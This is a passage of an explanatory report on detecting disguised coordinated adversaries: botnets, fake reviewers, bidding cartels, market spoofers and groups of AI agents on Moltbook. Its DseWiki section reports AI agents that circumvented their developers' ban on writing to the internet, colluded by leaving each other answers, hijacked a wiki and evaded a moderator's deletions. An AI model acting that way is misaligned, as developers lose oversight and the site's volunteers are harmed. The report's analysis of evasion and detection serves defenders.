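The puzzles also discourage some legitimate visitors. Kandula and colleagues showed them to half the outside visitors to their research group's home page. Excluding known robots, 55 percent of those visitors answered, as did 74 percent of those who looked at more than one page. Blocking by address can also shut out legitimate visitors who share an internet connection with a bot.

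The list of blocked addresses would need more memory today. To save space, Kill-Bots stores its counts in a table of about a million counters, and several addresses can share a counter. With 75,000 bots, about 2 percent of innocent addresses would be blocked because they share counters with bots. By the paper's formula, this would rise to about 38 percent with 500,000 bots. A larger table would solve the problem without changing the basic method.

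### Raising the number of bots an attack needs

Another approach is to limit how much work each bot can do before the server blocks it. An attacker then needs more bots for the same attack, even if the detector never catches a bot on its first request. In 2009, Oikonomou and Mirkovic designed three defences of this kind in *Modeling Human Behavior for Defense against Flash-Crowd Attacks*. They note that the signs identified by Jung and colleagues, such as many visitors from networks that had never contacted the site, help reveal an attack but do not show which visitors are bots.

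Their first defence checks timing. It divides each visitor's requests into sessions and measures how many requests each session contains, how quickly they come and how long the visitor pauses in between. People browse in bursts, whereas a bot has to keep up a steady flow to be useful to the attacker. The researchers trained decision trees on real website logs mixed with simulated bots.

The next defence checks the order in which a visitor requests pages. It estimates from past logs how often people follow each link, then uses these probabilities to score each visitor's path. People tend to choose the same few popular links, while a bot that picks links at random soon takes an unlikely path. On one research institute's site, a score threshold of 0.05 flagged none of the legitimate visitors and missed 1.94 percent of the simulated bots' paths.

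The last defence adds links that people cannot see, such as tiny images or text the same colour as the background. A visitor that follows one is probably a program reading the page's source code.

Oikonomou and Mirkovic calculated how many bots an attacker would need to sustain 1,000 requests per second for ten minutes, or 600,000 requests. In the page-order test, no bot made more than 47 requests before detection, so the attacker would need at least 12,700 bots (600,000/47). If half the links on a page are invisible, a bot that chooses at random will follow an invisible link by its second request on average, so the attacker would need 300,000 bots.

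| Defence | Evidence | Bots needed |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of requests | Logs from five organisations, simulated bots | at least 25,000 |
| Order of pages | Logs from one site, simulated bots | about 12,700 |
| Invisible links | Calculation only | about 300,000 |

Oikonomou and Mirkovic estimated that 95 percent of attacks at the time used fewer than 10,000 bots and 99 percent used fewer than 20,000, so all three defences would have stopped most attackers. However, a botnet with 500,000 active addresses exceeds every figure in the table. The timing defence's false-positive rate was mostly below 0.1 percent when the training and test logs came from the same site. The rate was higher when the researchers trained the defence on a quiet site and tested it on a busy one, so a provider would have to learn what is normal for each service.

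Mirkovic and others later developed the approach into a system called FRADE. Tandon, Palia and colleagues tested it on three real web servers. Their paper, *Defending Web Servers Against Flash Crowd Attacks*, reports that the earlier defences could not handle an attacker who knew how they worked. In their tests, FRADE blocked simple bots after 3 to 5 requests and stealthier ones after 15 to 19, and it raised the number of bots needed for a successful attack from one to 8,000.

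Tandon and colleagues then extrapolate that if attacks normally use 3,000 to 6,000 bots and FRADE multiplies the requirement by 8,000, an attacker would need 24 to 48 million, more than even the botnet of 13.5 million devices. This assumes that today's attackers use no more bots than they need and that the multiplier stays the same for larger servers. The measured figure of 8,000 bots is better supported, and a modern botnet can easily supply that many. It is therefore uncertain how much FRADE would protect a large site.

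### When the visitors are AI agents

Several of these defences distinguish people from programs, so they stop working when legitimate visitors are AI agents. Kandula and colleagues assume that most online services value human visitors much more than automated ones, and Tandon and colleagues recommend FRADE for services whose legitimate requests come from people. An innocent agent may work at a steady pace for hours, visit pages in an order no person would choose and follow an invisible link because it reads the source code. If every innocent agent looks automated, c for that signal is 100 percent, and the signal cannot help a provider pick out malicious agents.

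Another problem with puzzles is that programs can now solve them. *FRADE Flash cRowd Attack DEfense*, a poster about the project, already lists CAPTCHAs as vulnerable to machine learning. Computational puzzles, which make the visitor's machine perform a long calculation, could replace them and would work for both people and agents. But Kandula and colleagues rejected this defense against botnets, because an attacker with thousands of hijacked machines has plenty of computing power.

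Flow correlation would probably be less reliable too. It works if traffic from legitimate visitors is more varied than traffic from the botnet, but legitimate agents that share a model, a tool and a schedule may send very similar traffic. A threshold chosen for crowds of football fans could flag a large group of legitimate agents that all send invoices at midnight. None of these studies tested crowds of legitimate agents, so the size of the problem is unknown.

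The condition on the number of bots also applies to AI agents, but the scarce resource is different. A botnet owner has to infect devices, while someone running AI agents can start thousands on rented servers. When a provider judges accounts, the number of convincing accounts matters more than the number of machines. If new accounts are free, an attacker can create as many as the attack requires and give each one a normal amount of work. Fees and identity checks make this harder, but they also burden legitimate customers.

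The earlier calculation of how many bots an attacker needs can also help a provider set limits. If an attacker wants to copy 600,000 records and the provider blocks each account after 50, the attacker needs 12,000 accounts. Halving the limit to 25 doubles that number, even if the provider cannot at first tell malicious accounts from innocent ones. But a limit that low may also interrupt legitimate agents, which often handle more records than a person would.

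Admission control is the defense that applies most directly to AI agents, because a server has to protect itself from overload whether its visitors are people or programs. A provider can cap how much each account uses and admit new work only when it has capacity. It can also ask agents to slow down during a surge and block those that keep sending requests, much as Kill-Bots blocks visitors that ignore its puzzles. Innocent agents would have to slow down when asked to avoid being blocked, and a badly written agent that retries every failed task immediately would look like an attacker.

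Admission control protects a service only from excessive demand. Malicious agents can steal data or make fraudulent payments at a rate the server handles easily, so limiting total traffic will not stop them.

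## Fraud, cartels and market manipulation: adversaries who adapt

A botnet that browses like a crowd of people has to slow down so much that it may no longer overload its target. Other adversaries also give something up when they imitate normal behaviour. Research on fake reviews, rigged auctions and market manipulation gives some idea of how much they give up, because it models how adversaries respond to detectors.

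### Fake reviewers who also review bestsellers

Some sellers buy fake reviews for their products, and some public figures buy fake followers. An account that only reviewed or followed paying customers would stand out, so fake accounts also review well-liked products or follow famous singers. Fraud researchers call this camouflage, and it takes the fraudster almost no effort.

Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, designed an algorithm to find fake accounts despite such cover, even if the fraudster knows the whole network and how the algorithm works. It treats each review as a link between an account and a product, and looks for the densest block, where a block is any set of accounts and products:

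density = total weight of the links inside the block / number of accounts and products in the block

A link to a product with d reviews has a weight of 1/log(d + 5), so each link has a weight of 0.48 if the product has 3 reviews and 0.10 if it has 20,000. Like the similarity scores used on social media, this formula gives less weight to popular items, which attract many innocent reviewers.

Camouflage cannot lower the density of a fraudulent block. The links between fake accounts and the products they were paid to promote stay in the block whatever else the accounts do, and each link's weight depends only on how many reviews the product has. If the weight depended instead on how many reviews the account had written, a fake account could dilute its suspicious links by reviewing hundreds of other products.

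Checking every possible block would take far too long, so the algorithm works greedily.

1. Start with all accounts and products.
2. Remove the account or product whose remaining links have the least total weight. Repeat until nothing is left.
3. Of all the blocks that existed along the way, return the densest.

Suppose 20 honest accounts each review the same two bestsellers, A and B. The sellers of three other products pay three fake accounts to review all three. Each fake account also reviews one bestseller as cover, with two choosing A and one choosing B. At the start, each honest account's links weigh 0.61 in total, less than those of any product or fake account, so the algorithm removes the honest accounts first.

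| What remains | Accounts and products | Total weight | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 28 | 17.4 | 0.62 |
| After removing the 20 honest accounts | 8 | 5.2 | 0.66 |
| After removing bestseller B | 7 | 4.9 | 0.70 |
| After removing bestseller A | 6 | 4.3 | 0.72 |
| After removing one fake account | 5 | 2.9 | 0.58 |

The algorithm returns the block with a density of 0.72, which contains exactly the three fake accounts and the three products whose sellers paid them. If every link had the same weight, the densest block would be the entire network, and the algorithm would also flag all 20 honest accounts.

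More camouflage would not hide the fake accounts here, but it could put innocent products on the provider's list. If each fake account reviewed both bestsellers, the densest block would include those two products as well and have a density of 0.77.

### How much fraud can stay hidden

The greedy method does not always find the densest block, but Hooi and colleagues prove that the block it returns is at least half as dense as the densest one. This limits how much fraud can escape. A block of m fake accounts and n paying products can stay hidden only if the number of links between them is at most

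2 × (m + n) × (density of the returned block) × log(m/λ + 5)

Here λ is the smallest share of a paying product's reviews that are fake. Hooi and colleagues set it at one half. They reason that a seller gains little if only a tiny share of the reviews are fake. The assumption also limits how popular a paying product can be. If 50 fake accounts supply at least half of its reviews, it has at most 100 reviews, so each link still has a fairly high weight.

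In data from TripAdvisor, 50 fake accounts serving between 100 and 1,000 businesses can stay hidden only if they make fewer than 2 percent of the possible links between accounts and businesses. Each business would then get less than one fake review on average (2 percent of 50 is 1), so it would have little reason to pay for the service.

The limit was looser on the three other networks that Hooi and colleagues examined, and loosest on Amazon. They explain that it depends mainly on the densest innocent block, because a much less dense fraudulent block is unlikely to be detected. Benign coordination therefore limits detection here too. Fake accounts would be harder to detect in a network with tightly knit fan clubs, or with thousands of agents that all use the same few obscure tools.

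To test the algorithm, Hooi and colleagues added 200 fake accounts and 200 products with paid reviews to a sample of 2,000 Amazon accounts and 2,000 products. The fake accounts used no camouflage, random camouflage or camouflage aimed at popular products. In a fourth version, they simulated a fraudster hijacking real customers' accounts. The algorithm had an F1 above 0.95 in all four versions as long as at least 4 percent of the possible links between the fraudulent accounts and products were present. SpokEn, an older method, reached 0.9 only when there was no camouflage and more than 6 percent of the links were present.

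This test was fairly easy because few innocent groups could have looked like the fraudulent one. The honest accounts wrote only about 1.2 reviews each in the sample, while a fake account at the 4 percent level wrote about eight for paying products alone.

Hooi and colleagues also ran the algorithm on a record of Twitter from July 2009, with 41.7 million users and 1.47 billion follows. It returned a block in which 4,031 accounts made 68 percent of all possible follows of 4,313 others. The researchers checked 125 accounts from each side by hand, mixed with unflagged accounts so that they did not know which had been flagged. Of the followers, 57 percent looked fraudulent or no longer had an active account, as did 40 percent of the accounts they followed, compared with 25 percent of unflagged accounts with similar numbers of followers and 12 percent of random ones. The algorithm did clearly better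 than chance, but many of the accounts it flagged showed no obvious sign of fraud, and some may have been innocent.

Fraudsters can respond by spreading their work over more accounts. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) reports that FRAUDAR is vulnerable to this. Suppose a fraudster has sold 100 fake reviews to each of 100 sellers. If the same 100 accounts write all 10,000 reviews, the density of the block is about 10.7. If 10,000 accounts write one review each, the density falls to about 0.2. The fraudster then needs a hundred times as many accounts, so how well the detector works depends on how much an account costs.

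Other detection methods use evidence beyond the pattern of links. *HoloScope* (2017) also uses sudden spikes in activity, and had a higher F-measure than competing methods on data from Sina Weibo, a Chinese microblog service. *CAMERA* (2026) deals with fraudsters who disguise their text as well as their links. In its tests, methods that counter only disguised links did well on Reddit data but poorly on other datasets, such as Instagram. CAMERA learns which kind of evidence is most informative in each network, and did better than earlier methods on most of the datasets.

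### Bids that no competing firm would make

Governments often buy construction work through sealed-bid auctions, in which the lowest bidder wins and receives the price it bid. Cartel members agree in advance which of them will win, and the others submit higher bids for show. Regulators look for signs of such agreements, but many of these also have innocent causes. For example, bids from competing firms rise together when cement becomes more expensive.

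*Collusion in Public Procurement* (Chassang and Kawai, 2025) gives other examples. Firms may seem to take turns winning because a firm that has just won a large contract is busy, which raises its costs. One firm may keep winning the same contract because it is closest to the site. The US Department of Justice and Canada's Competition Bureau list both patterns as warning signs of a cartel.

In *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2022) looked for bidding patterns that competing firms would not produce whatever their costs. They examined about 7,100 auctions held by Japanese municipalities and 78,000 held by a national ministry. In both sets, losing bids very close to the winning bid were surprisingly rare. This is suspicious because the winner could have asked for a little more and still won.

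A simple inequality makes this precise. A competing firm chooses the bid with the highest expected profit, so it should not be able to gain by raising all its bids by some fraction ρ. This requires that

share of auctions won with the higher bids ≤ share won with the actual bids / (1 + ρ)

Suppose a firm bids in 1,000 auctions and wins 200. Because all bids become public, a regulator can calculate how many it would have won with bids 2 percent higher. If the firm is competing, that number should be about 196 or fewer, allowing for chance. If it would still have won all 200, it passed up extra profit in each auction it won.

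The inequality holds even for a firm with no costs. A firm with costs gains proportionally more profit from the same price rise, so its wins would have to fall further to make the rise unattractive. A high cement price therefore cannot explain a violation. Unlike conditioning on a shared schedule, the test needs no record of the common cause.

It still assumes that firms are right on average about their chances of winning, and that winning one contract doesn't change a firm's costs in later auctions. A violation also doesn't prove that firms made an agreement, because a firm might just bid badly. Chassang and colleagues think frequent violations are unlikely to be errors, since firms have many chances to learn.

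If firms had cut their bids by 2 percent, they would have won 349 percent more auctions in the municipal data and 307 percent more in the national data. By a rough calculation, the cut would have raised a firm's profits unless its profit margin was below about 3 percent. Competing firms with ordinary margins would presumably have made such a cut.

Other evidence points to cartels. In national auctions, the gap around the winning bid was much larger when bids were above 90 percent of the maximum price than when they were below 80 percent, as one would expect if cartels were raising prices. Japan's competition authority had accused four groups of firms in the national data of bid rigging. In three of the groups, the gap disappeared after the investigation began. The fourth, which made prestressed concrete, at first denied the accusations and seems to have continued colluding for some time.

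A related method can help detect collusion when firms keep winning the same contract. *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues, 2021) compares firms that barely won with firms that barely lost. If the firms are competing, a near tie could have gone either way, so narrow winners should be no more likely than narrow losers to have held the contract before.

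Chassang and Kawai describe how this worked on auctions to supply milk to schools in Ohio. In the 1980s, dairies around Cincinnati agreed to let each school district's existing supplier win. Existing suppliers usually won elsewhere in the data too, so a detector that flagged this pattern would have flagged innocent dairies. But around Cincinnati, dairies that won narrowly were much more likely to be the existing supplier than dairies that lost narrowly, which was not the case elsewhere.

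### Can a cartel benefit from the regulator's test?

Cartels may change their behaviour once they know how a regulator looks for them. *Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) shows that a badly chosen test can even help them. In its example, the regulator investigates every firm in an industry if the winning bid suddenly jumps or falls. Each cartel member is tempted to undercut the agreed price and take the contract, but under this test the fall in price exposes every firm to a penalty, including the one that cheated. Firms that were too impatient to keep prices high without the test can then do so, because the regulator in effect punishes cheating for them.

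Ortner and colleagues recommend "safe tests," which a competing firm almost always passes, given enough data, even if its rivals are colluding. A cartel cannot use a safe test to threaten its members, because a member that cheats by bidding competitively will pass it. The researchers prove that when a regulator uses safe tests over a long enough period, the range of collusive arrangements firms can sustain does not grow appreciably.

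A safe test can also make collusion less profitable. In a simple model with two firms, a cartel profits most when both always bid the maximum price. Their bids then always tie, so a regulator can test for too many close bids. This test is safe if preparing a bid costs money. A competing firm would pay that cost only if the contract was worth winning, so it would not keep losing narrowly when bidding slightly less would win it many more contracts. To pass the test, the cartel must charge less than the maximum price in some auctions. This lowers the value of staying in the cartel, and if the firms were only just patient enough to collude, the cartel collapses.

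The cartel might instead tell its members to keep their bids apart. But this leaves a gap, with too few losing bids close to the winning bid, and the cartel fails the test that Chassang and colleagues developed. Ortner and colleagues found such a gap in about 400 auctions in the Japanese city of Tsuchiura, where earlier work had found evidence of collusion. They think it may show firms adapting to regulators, but call the evidence suggestive. The gap could also arise if somebody coordinates the bids for the cartel.

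Under the general limit on detection, α/c + TV, a safe test has a small α because it flags almost no competing firms, even those whose bids move together. It therefore relies on TV to detect cartels, and a cartel can reduce TV by adapting. Ortner and colleagues predict that any cartel that survives will adapt until it nearly always passes. So a regulator that sees no failures cannot tell whether the firms are competing or are a cartel that has adapted, although the test may have lowered prices in either case.

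### A manipulator trained to look like a market maker

In *Market Manipulation* (2020), Wang and Wellman let a simulated trader learn to imitate innocent behaviour and measured what it lost by doing so. The trader practises spoofing, placing orders it does not intend to carry out in order to mislead others. To push a price up, it buys some shares, places large buy orders just below the best current offer to suggest strong demand, and then sells its shares at the higher price. It imitates a market maker, a legitimate trader that continually offers to both buy and sell.

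Wang and Wellman used a simulated market because hardly any real order records are labelled as manipulation. They trained on 8,896 sets of simulated orders and tested on another 2,048. They repeated the same steps in each of three rounds.

1. Train a neural network to rewrite the manipulator's orders so that the current detector mistakes them for a market maker's. A penalty for large changes is meant to preserve the manipulation.
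2. Run the rewritten orders in the simulated market, with everything else unchanged, and measure how much they move the price.
3. Retrain the detector on the original orders and all the rewritten versions so far.

| Strategy | Average payoff | Price effect kept | Caught by the previous detector | Caught after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original spoofing | 411 | 100% | no earlier detector | 100% |
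| Disguise, round 1 | 362 | 50% | 0.59% | 100% |
| Disguise, round 2 | 310 | 30% | 0% | 100% |
| Disguise, round 3 | 303 | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| Same purchases and sales, no spoofing | 324 | 0% | not tested | not tested |

The disguise evaded each existing detector almost completely but became steadily less useful. From the second round on, the manipulator earned no more than it would have without spoofing. The remaining 22 percent of the price effect is also an overestimate. The measure counts any effect in the wrong direction as zero, so random price movements raise the average, and even a real market maker's orders scored 15 percent.

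Imitating a market maker is expensive for a spoofer because a market maker's buy and sell orders are roughly balanced, and spoofing works by creating a false imbalance. As the disguise improved, the spoofer placed smaller orders on both sides, and other traders accepted more of the orders it had never meant to execute. A spoofer might lose less by imitating a trader with an innocent reason to buy a lot, such as a pension fund building a holding, but Wang and Wellman did not test this.

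The results for the retrained detector are probably too favourable, because Wang and Wellman gave it thousands of correctly labelled examples of each new disguise, which a regulator would rarely have. The neural network that disguised the manipulation learned to keep its orders similar to the original ones, but it did not learn directly from how they affected prices. Wang and Wellman acknowledge that a cleverer manipulator might preserve more of the effect on prices.

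The study also covers only a single trader. It gives no evidence on how much a group would lose if it divided the work so that each member looked balanced or inactive on its own.

### What a disguise costs

A disguise is expensive when the detector looks for something that the adversary needs in order to succeed.

| Adversary | What it needs | What it gives up to hide this |
|---|---|---|
| Seller of fake reviews | Many reviews for each paying product | Reviews per product, or money for more accounts |
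| Bidding cartel | A chosen winner at a high price | Some of the extra profit |
| Spoofer | Unbalanced orders that mislead others | Most of its effect on the price |

Other signals are much easier to change. A fake reviewer loses almost nothing by adding a review of a bestseller, and an operator of AI agents can easily change their wording or start them a few minutes apart. A group copying customer records for an outsider can change its schedule without losing anything, but if it sends fewer records, it steals less. A detector that measures how much data leaves the company is therefore harder to evade without a loss than one that measures timing.

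Detection power alone can therefore understate how useful a detector is. Suppose the provider can catch at most 20 percent of perfectly disguised groups, and the disguise reduces a group's effect by 78 percent, as it did for the spoofer by the third round. If the provider catches that 20 percent and stops them before they do any harm, the average harm per group falls to 0.8 × 0.22, or about 18 percent of what an undisguised group could do undetected, even though the detector misses four groups in five.

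But the adversary can make up for this by running more groups. It would need about six disguised groups to do as much harm as one undisguised group that nobody caught. That would be a serious obstacle for a cartel, because an industry has a limited number of firms. Somebody running AI agents may have little trouble adding groups, unless each one needs something scarce, such as verified accounts.

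### Goals that need nothing unusual

Some malicious goals require only actions that innocent agents also take, so an adversary can imitate normal behaviour and still fully achieve them. An agent whose job includes reading contracts can steal a trade secret by reading one contract and mentioning the secret in an ordinary message. A thousand accounts that each cast one dishonest vote can leave the same records as a thousand honest voters.

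Real cartels may sometimes be in this position. In a field experiment, Kawai and Nakabayashi showed some firms evidence of their own bid rigging and compared them with a control group. Afterwards, the firms' bids passed the researchers' test for bid rigging, but their prices did not change significantly. Kawai and Nakabayashi concluded that the firms were still colluding and had begun to hide the evidence. Apparently, the cartels could keep prices high without the bidding pattern that the test detected.

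This weakens the case for relying on any single test, even one that innocent firms pass. A regulator could look directly at prices, which a cartel cannot lower without losing money, but high prices have many innocent causes. Combining tests helps if passing one makes it harder to pass another, as with the tests for close bids and missing bids. Ortner and colleagues also show that a combination of safe tests is itself safe.

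It is sometimes easier to change the rules so that the malicious goal takes more effort and risk. *A Cloaking Mechanism to Mitigate Market Manipulation* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman, 2018) simulates a market that hides some of the current orders. A spoofer then has to probe the market to find out what is hidden, and in the simulations the effort and risk outweighed the gains.

Auction rules can weaken cartels in a similar way. Chassang and Kawai report that prices fell when Japan's transport ministry began scoring proposals on quality as well as price. They had expected scoring to raise prices among competing firms. Quality scores are subjective, so a cartel could no longer be sure that its chosen firm would win. The ministry did not have to identify any cartel to get this effect.

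A provider of AI agents could do something similar by giving each agent access only to the records its current task needs. A group that wants the whole customer database would then have to request many records unrelated to its tasks, which innocent agents rarely do. This would not stop an agent from stealing a single contract it has a good reason to read.

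## Field observation of AI agents: Moltbook and a German wiki

In 2026, outside researchers could record large numbers of AI agents acting in public in at least two places. Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, opened in January. In May and June, thousands of agents used a nearly abandoned German wiki as a message board. Agents in both places often acted alike, and researchers had trouble working out why.

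### Shared schedules, instructions and feeds

Moltbook resembles Reddit, but agents post through a programming interface and people mostly watch. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that keeps each agent's settings in text files. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) explains how these settings affect behaviour. A periodic "heartbeat" wakes the agent, which browses the forum, decides whether to post and goes dormant until the next heartbeat. Moltbook's instruction file sets a minimum of four hours between visits. It also suggests topics, such as something the agent did that day to help "your human".

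Agents whose owners have never heard of each other therefore wake on similar schedules and receive the same suggestions. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, found the phrase "my human" in about 9 percent of messages from the forum's first three and a half days, and remarked that the phrase has no parallel on human social media. Li traced the wording to Moltbook's instruction file. An analyst unaware of the file might have suspected a campaign. But the file does not explain most of what agents wrote, since only 2.5 percent of posts in Li's fourteen days of data matched its suggested topics.

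The list of new posts is another common cause. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that about half of the Moltbook posts that received comments got their first one within a minute. Direct replies shared only 3.2 percent of their vocabulary with the post, which suggests that many agents responded to whatever was at the top of the list. In Li's data, 86 percent of first contacts between two agents were comments on new posts with fewer than ten upvotes. A detector that links accounts when they comment on the same post within a minute would probably link many agents that had only read the same list.

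A university experiment shows that an innocent group of agents can look suspicious. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, put thirteen agents on Moltbook for a week. All thirteen ran on one virtual server, followed an identical heartbeat file and woke about 400 times each, roughly every 25 minutes. A detector that used only network addresses and timing could easily have mistaken them for a small bot farm. Their text was less alike, because the agents had different personality files, models or rules. The agents' average message length ranged from 9 to 261 words.

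Many other agents on Moltbook shared owners too. Li cites the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed to have.

### Copied messages

Holtz found that 34.1 percent of messages in the first days were exact duplicates. Li also cites a figure of about a third, but credits it to a different study. The most common text, which complained about "drowning in text", appeared 2,623 times. Of the next six, two advertised a joke cryptocurrency and two read like replies that would fit under almost any post. Holtz attributes 16.1 percent of all messages to these seven templates, but the counts listed for them add up to about 7.5 percent.

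Copying was also common in a separate dataset. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classified 51.2 percent of comments as exact duplicates of templates, one of which appeared 10,637 times. About a fifth of posts were also unoriginal.

On Moltbook, a detector that links accounts with identical text would find thousands of matches, and someone would still have to work out which ones came from a campaign. Reading the messages may not be enough to tell. Holtz found phrases repeated tens of thousands of times and could not say whether they were coordinated spam or the output of a model stuck in a loop.

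These figures are not estimates of c because they count messages rather than groups, and they mix advertising campaigns with agents that just had little to say.

### How regularly an agent posts

Li wanted to separate agents that follow their own schedule from agents whose owners tell them when to post. A scheduled agent should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person gives instructions whenever it suits them. To measure this, Li used the coefficient of variation (CoV):

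CoV = standard deviation of the intervals between posts / mean interval

Suppose one agent posts at intervals of 4, 3, 5 and 4 hours. The mean is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.7, so the CoV is 0.18. Another agent posts at intervals of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours. Its mean is also 4 hours, but the standard deviation is about 5.8, so the CoV is 1.4. The two agents post equally often, but only the first seems to follow a schedule.

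| CoV | Li's interpretation | Authors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Above 1 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% |

The table covers only the 9,838 of 55,932 authors who posted at least five times. The other 82 percent had too few posts to classify, so the method cannot assess an operator who uses many accounts a few times each.

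The thresholds are also strict, because agents decide at each heartbeat whether to post. If an agent wakes exactly every four hours and posts with probability p each time, its CoV is √(1 − p). An agent that posts at half its heartbeats has a CoV of 0.71 and is classed as unclear, even though nobody is directing it. To be classed as autonomous, it would have to post at more than three-quarters of its heartbeats.

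### The shutdown as a test

Li had no list of agents known to be acting on human instructions, so the main check on the method used data from an outage. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours after a security breach and reset every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li reasoned that agents under direct human control would return first, because their owners would notice the problem sooner. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 percent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall.

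The shutdown may have produced some of this difference. If an agent posted exactly every four hours for fourteen days, apart from one 48-hour gap around the shutdown, that gap alone would raise its CoV from 0 to about 1.1, and Li's thresholds would classify it as human-influenced. Li describes excluding intervals shorter than a second but does not mention excluding the shutdown. If the gap was included, it would tend to make agents that posted both before and after it look irregular, however they worked, but would not affect agents that posted only before or only after it.

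Li's results for shorter periods are consistent with this explanation. Among authors with enough posts, 47.9 percent had regular timing between 3 and 6 February, just after the restart, and 39.3 percent did between 7 and 10 February, compared with 15.3 percent over the full fourteen days. But an agent's habits also have less time to change in a short period, so the gap is probably not the only reason the figure for the full period is lower.

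The paper has other inconsistencies. The 36.9 percent used for comparison does not match the 54.8 percent of authors that Li classified as irregular. In one passage, human-operated agents return first, but in another, scheduled agents return before them. The paper gives 31 January as one start date for the shutdown, which would make it about 68 hours long, but a length of 44 hours fits only a start on 1 February. Li also counts 101 comments by four very active accounts on 2 February, when the forum should have been offline. Li wrote the paper in under three weeks with extensive help from AI tools, and warns that errors may remain. The test therefore only weakly supports the method.

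### Irregular timing and human direction

In August 2026 the philosopher Holly Lewis objected in *Autoreflection* that irregular posting does not prove human direction. Lewis (2026) accepts that regular timing is good evidence of automation, because a person is unlikely to post exactly on the hour and half-hour, day and night, for a week. But an automated agent's posting can become irregular for many reasons. The agent may respond when another agent mentions it, retry after reaching a usage limit, or stop because its owner has closed a laptop or run out of credit.

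Lewis describes agents whose timing reveals automation in a different way. One, called eudaemon_0, wrote 6,224 comments in eleven days, nearly half of them less than five seconds after the previous one. Some pairs of comments, each over 500 characters long, arrived within milliseconds of each other. Li's measure would not detect this because it excludes comments and counts only steady intervals as a sign of automation.

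Such speed shows that a program submitted the text, but not who decided its content. A person could have written the comments in advance or told the agent what to argue. Regular timing has the same weakness. Li acknowledges that an operator could prompt an agent at fixed intervals, but expects this to take sustained effort. It may take very little, since Wilson and colleagues started their agents with an ordinary task scheduler.

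### Timing and malice

Whether a person directs an agent is a separate question from whether the agent does harm. A scammer can run an agent on a four-hour schedule, and a hobbyist can prompt one at odd hours for fun. Li found almost no association between an author's timing and how promotional its posts were (Cramér's V = 0.04, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). Li says the method cannot separate manipulation from testing, collaboration or art.

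Researchers had to judge malice on Moltbook from what agents wrote. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) used a language model to sort 228,684 posts by content and classed 18.28 percent as harmful. Most of these were in a category for manipulative rhetoric that 10a Labs thinks may be too broad. Only 1.48 percent of all posts were classed as explicitly malicious, such as attempts to steal passwords or make other agents run dangerous commands. A security expert checked this category by hand.

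10a Labs also found two spam campaigns, with a peak of about 5,000 posts in one minute. Counting posts per minute would reveal a burst of that size, so these campaigns are poor evidence of how well a detector would work against a disguised group.

### Four accounts that wrote a third of the comments

Li also found four accounts that together wrote 131,399 comments, or 32.4 percent of those collected up to 5 February. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and three-quarters of the gaps were under a minute. The "sub-second coordination" described in Li's summary came later, when the accounts began sending comments in near-simultaneous batches.

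Li concludes that one person controlled all four accounts, since independent agents would not coordinate so precisely by chance. But nearly all of the accounts' comments with usable timestamps came on a single day, at an average of more than one per second. At that rate, two unconnected programs working through the same list of new posts would often comment on the same post within seconds. Li does not report a comparison with such programs. The sudden burst of activity from all four accounts on the same day is probably better evidence of a shared operator than the 12-second gap.

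The accounts' comments showed no sign of a shared template. They varied more than those of ordinary accounts, with an average similarity of 0.16 between two comments by the same account, compared with 0.26 for ordinary accounts. Li thinks the accounts had either several operators or deliberately varied prompts. A detector that relied on matching text would have missed them, although their high volume was obvious. After 5 February, their share of comments fell to 0.5 percent.

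### The agents on DseWiki

On 4 September 2026, four researchers from the Nightingale Collective published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. It describes how AI agents took over DseWiki, a German programming wiki that anyone can edit. According to Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet*, the wiki had received about ten edits in the twenty years before agents began flooding it on 11 May.

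The agents were working on research questions with time limits. Their developers had tried to stop them from writing to the internet, but the agents got around the restriction and left answers for one another on the wiki. The Nightingale researchers estimate that the agents posted about 18,000 times in six weeks, under more than 3,700 names. The researchers call this collusion, meaning cooperation that gives agents an advantage on a task in a way their developers did not intend.

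A volunteer moderator noticed the pages on 2 June and began deleting them as spam. At the peak, the moderator removed about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400. The moderator also restored the wiki's front page at least nine times after agents replaced it. When agents found that the moderator was deleting pages alphabetically, some began starting their page names with "ZZZ".

About half the accounts had names that seemed to refer to OpenAI, and server records linked much of the activity to Microsoft's cloud service. The researchers concluded that the agents belonged to OpenAI, which had not confirmed this when Gulf News reported the story. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes them as models in training, but the Nightingale researchers were unsure whether the task was part of training or a test.

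Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, reports that the coordination went undetected until late August. The moderator had seen the same pages almost three months earlier but had not recognised what the agents were doing. The agents had not hidden their coordination; they used words such as "relay" in their messages and often signed them.

### A test that always found coordination

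The Nightingale researchers quoted many of the agents' messages but did not test statistically how much the agents coordinated. Murtuza (2026), in the single-author October preprint *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, tried to do so using the researchers' released data, which contain 14,591 revisions and 3,103 labelled identities. The paper's most useful result is an error that Murtuza found in the first version of the analysis.

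Murtuza used a permutation test, which creates a null model by shuffling the data. If agents coordinate, edits to the same page at about the same time should come from different agents more often than they would by chance.

1. List every pair of edits to the same page within 24 hours, ignoring who made them.
2. Count the pairs in which the two edits came from different agents.
3. Shuffle the agents' names among the edits, leaving the pages and times as they are, and count again. Repeat this 2,000 times.
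4. Calculate the p-value. For a test that looks only for unusually many mixed pairs, this is (1 + the number of shuffles with at least as many mixed pairs as the real data) / 2,001.

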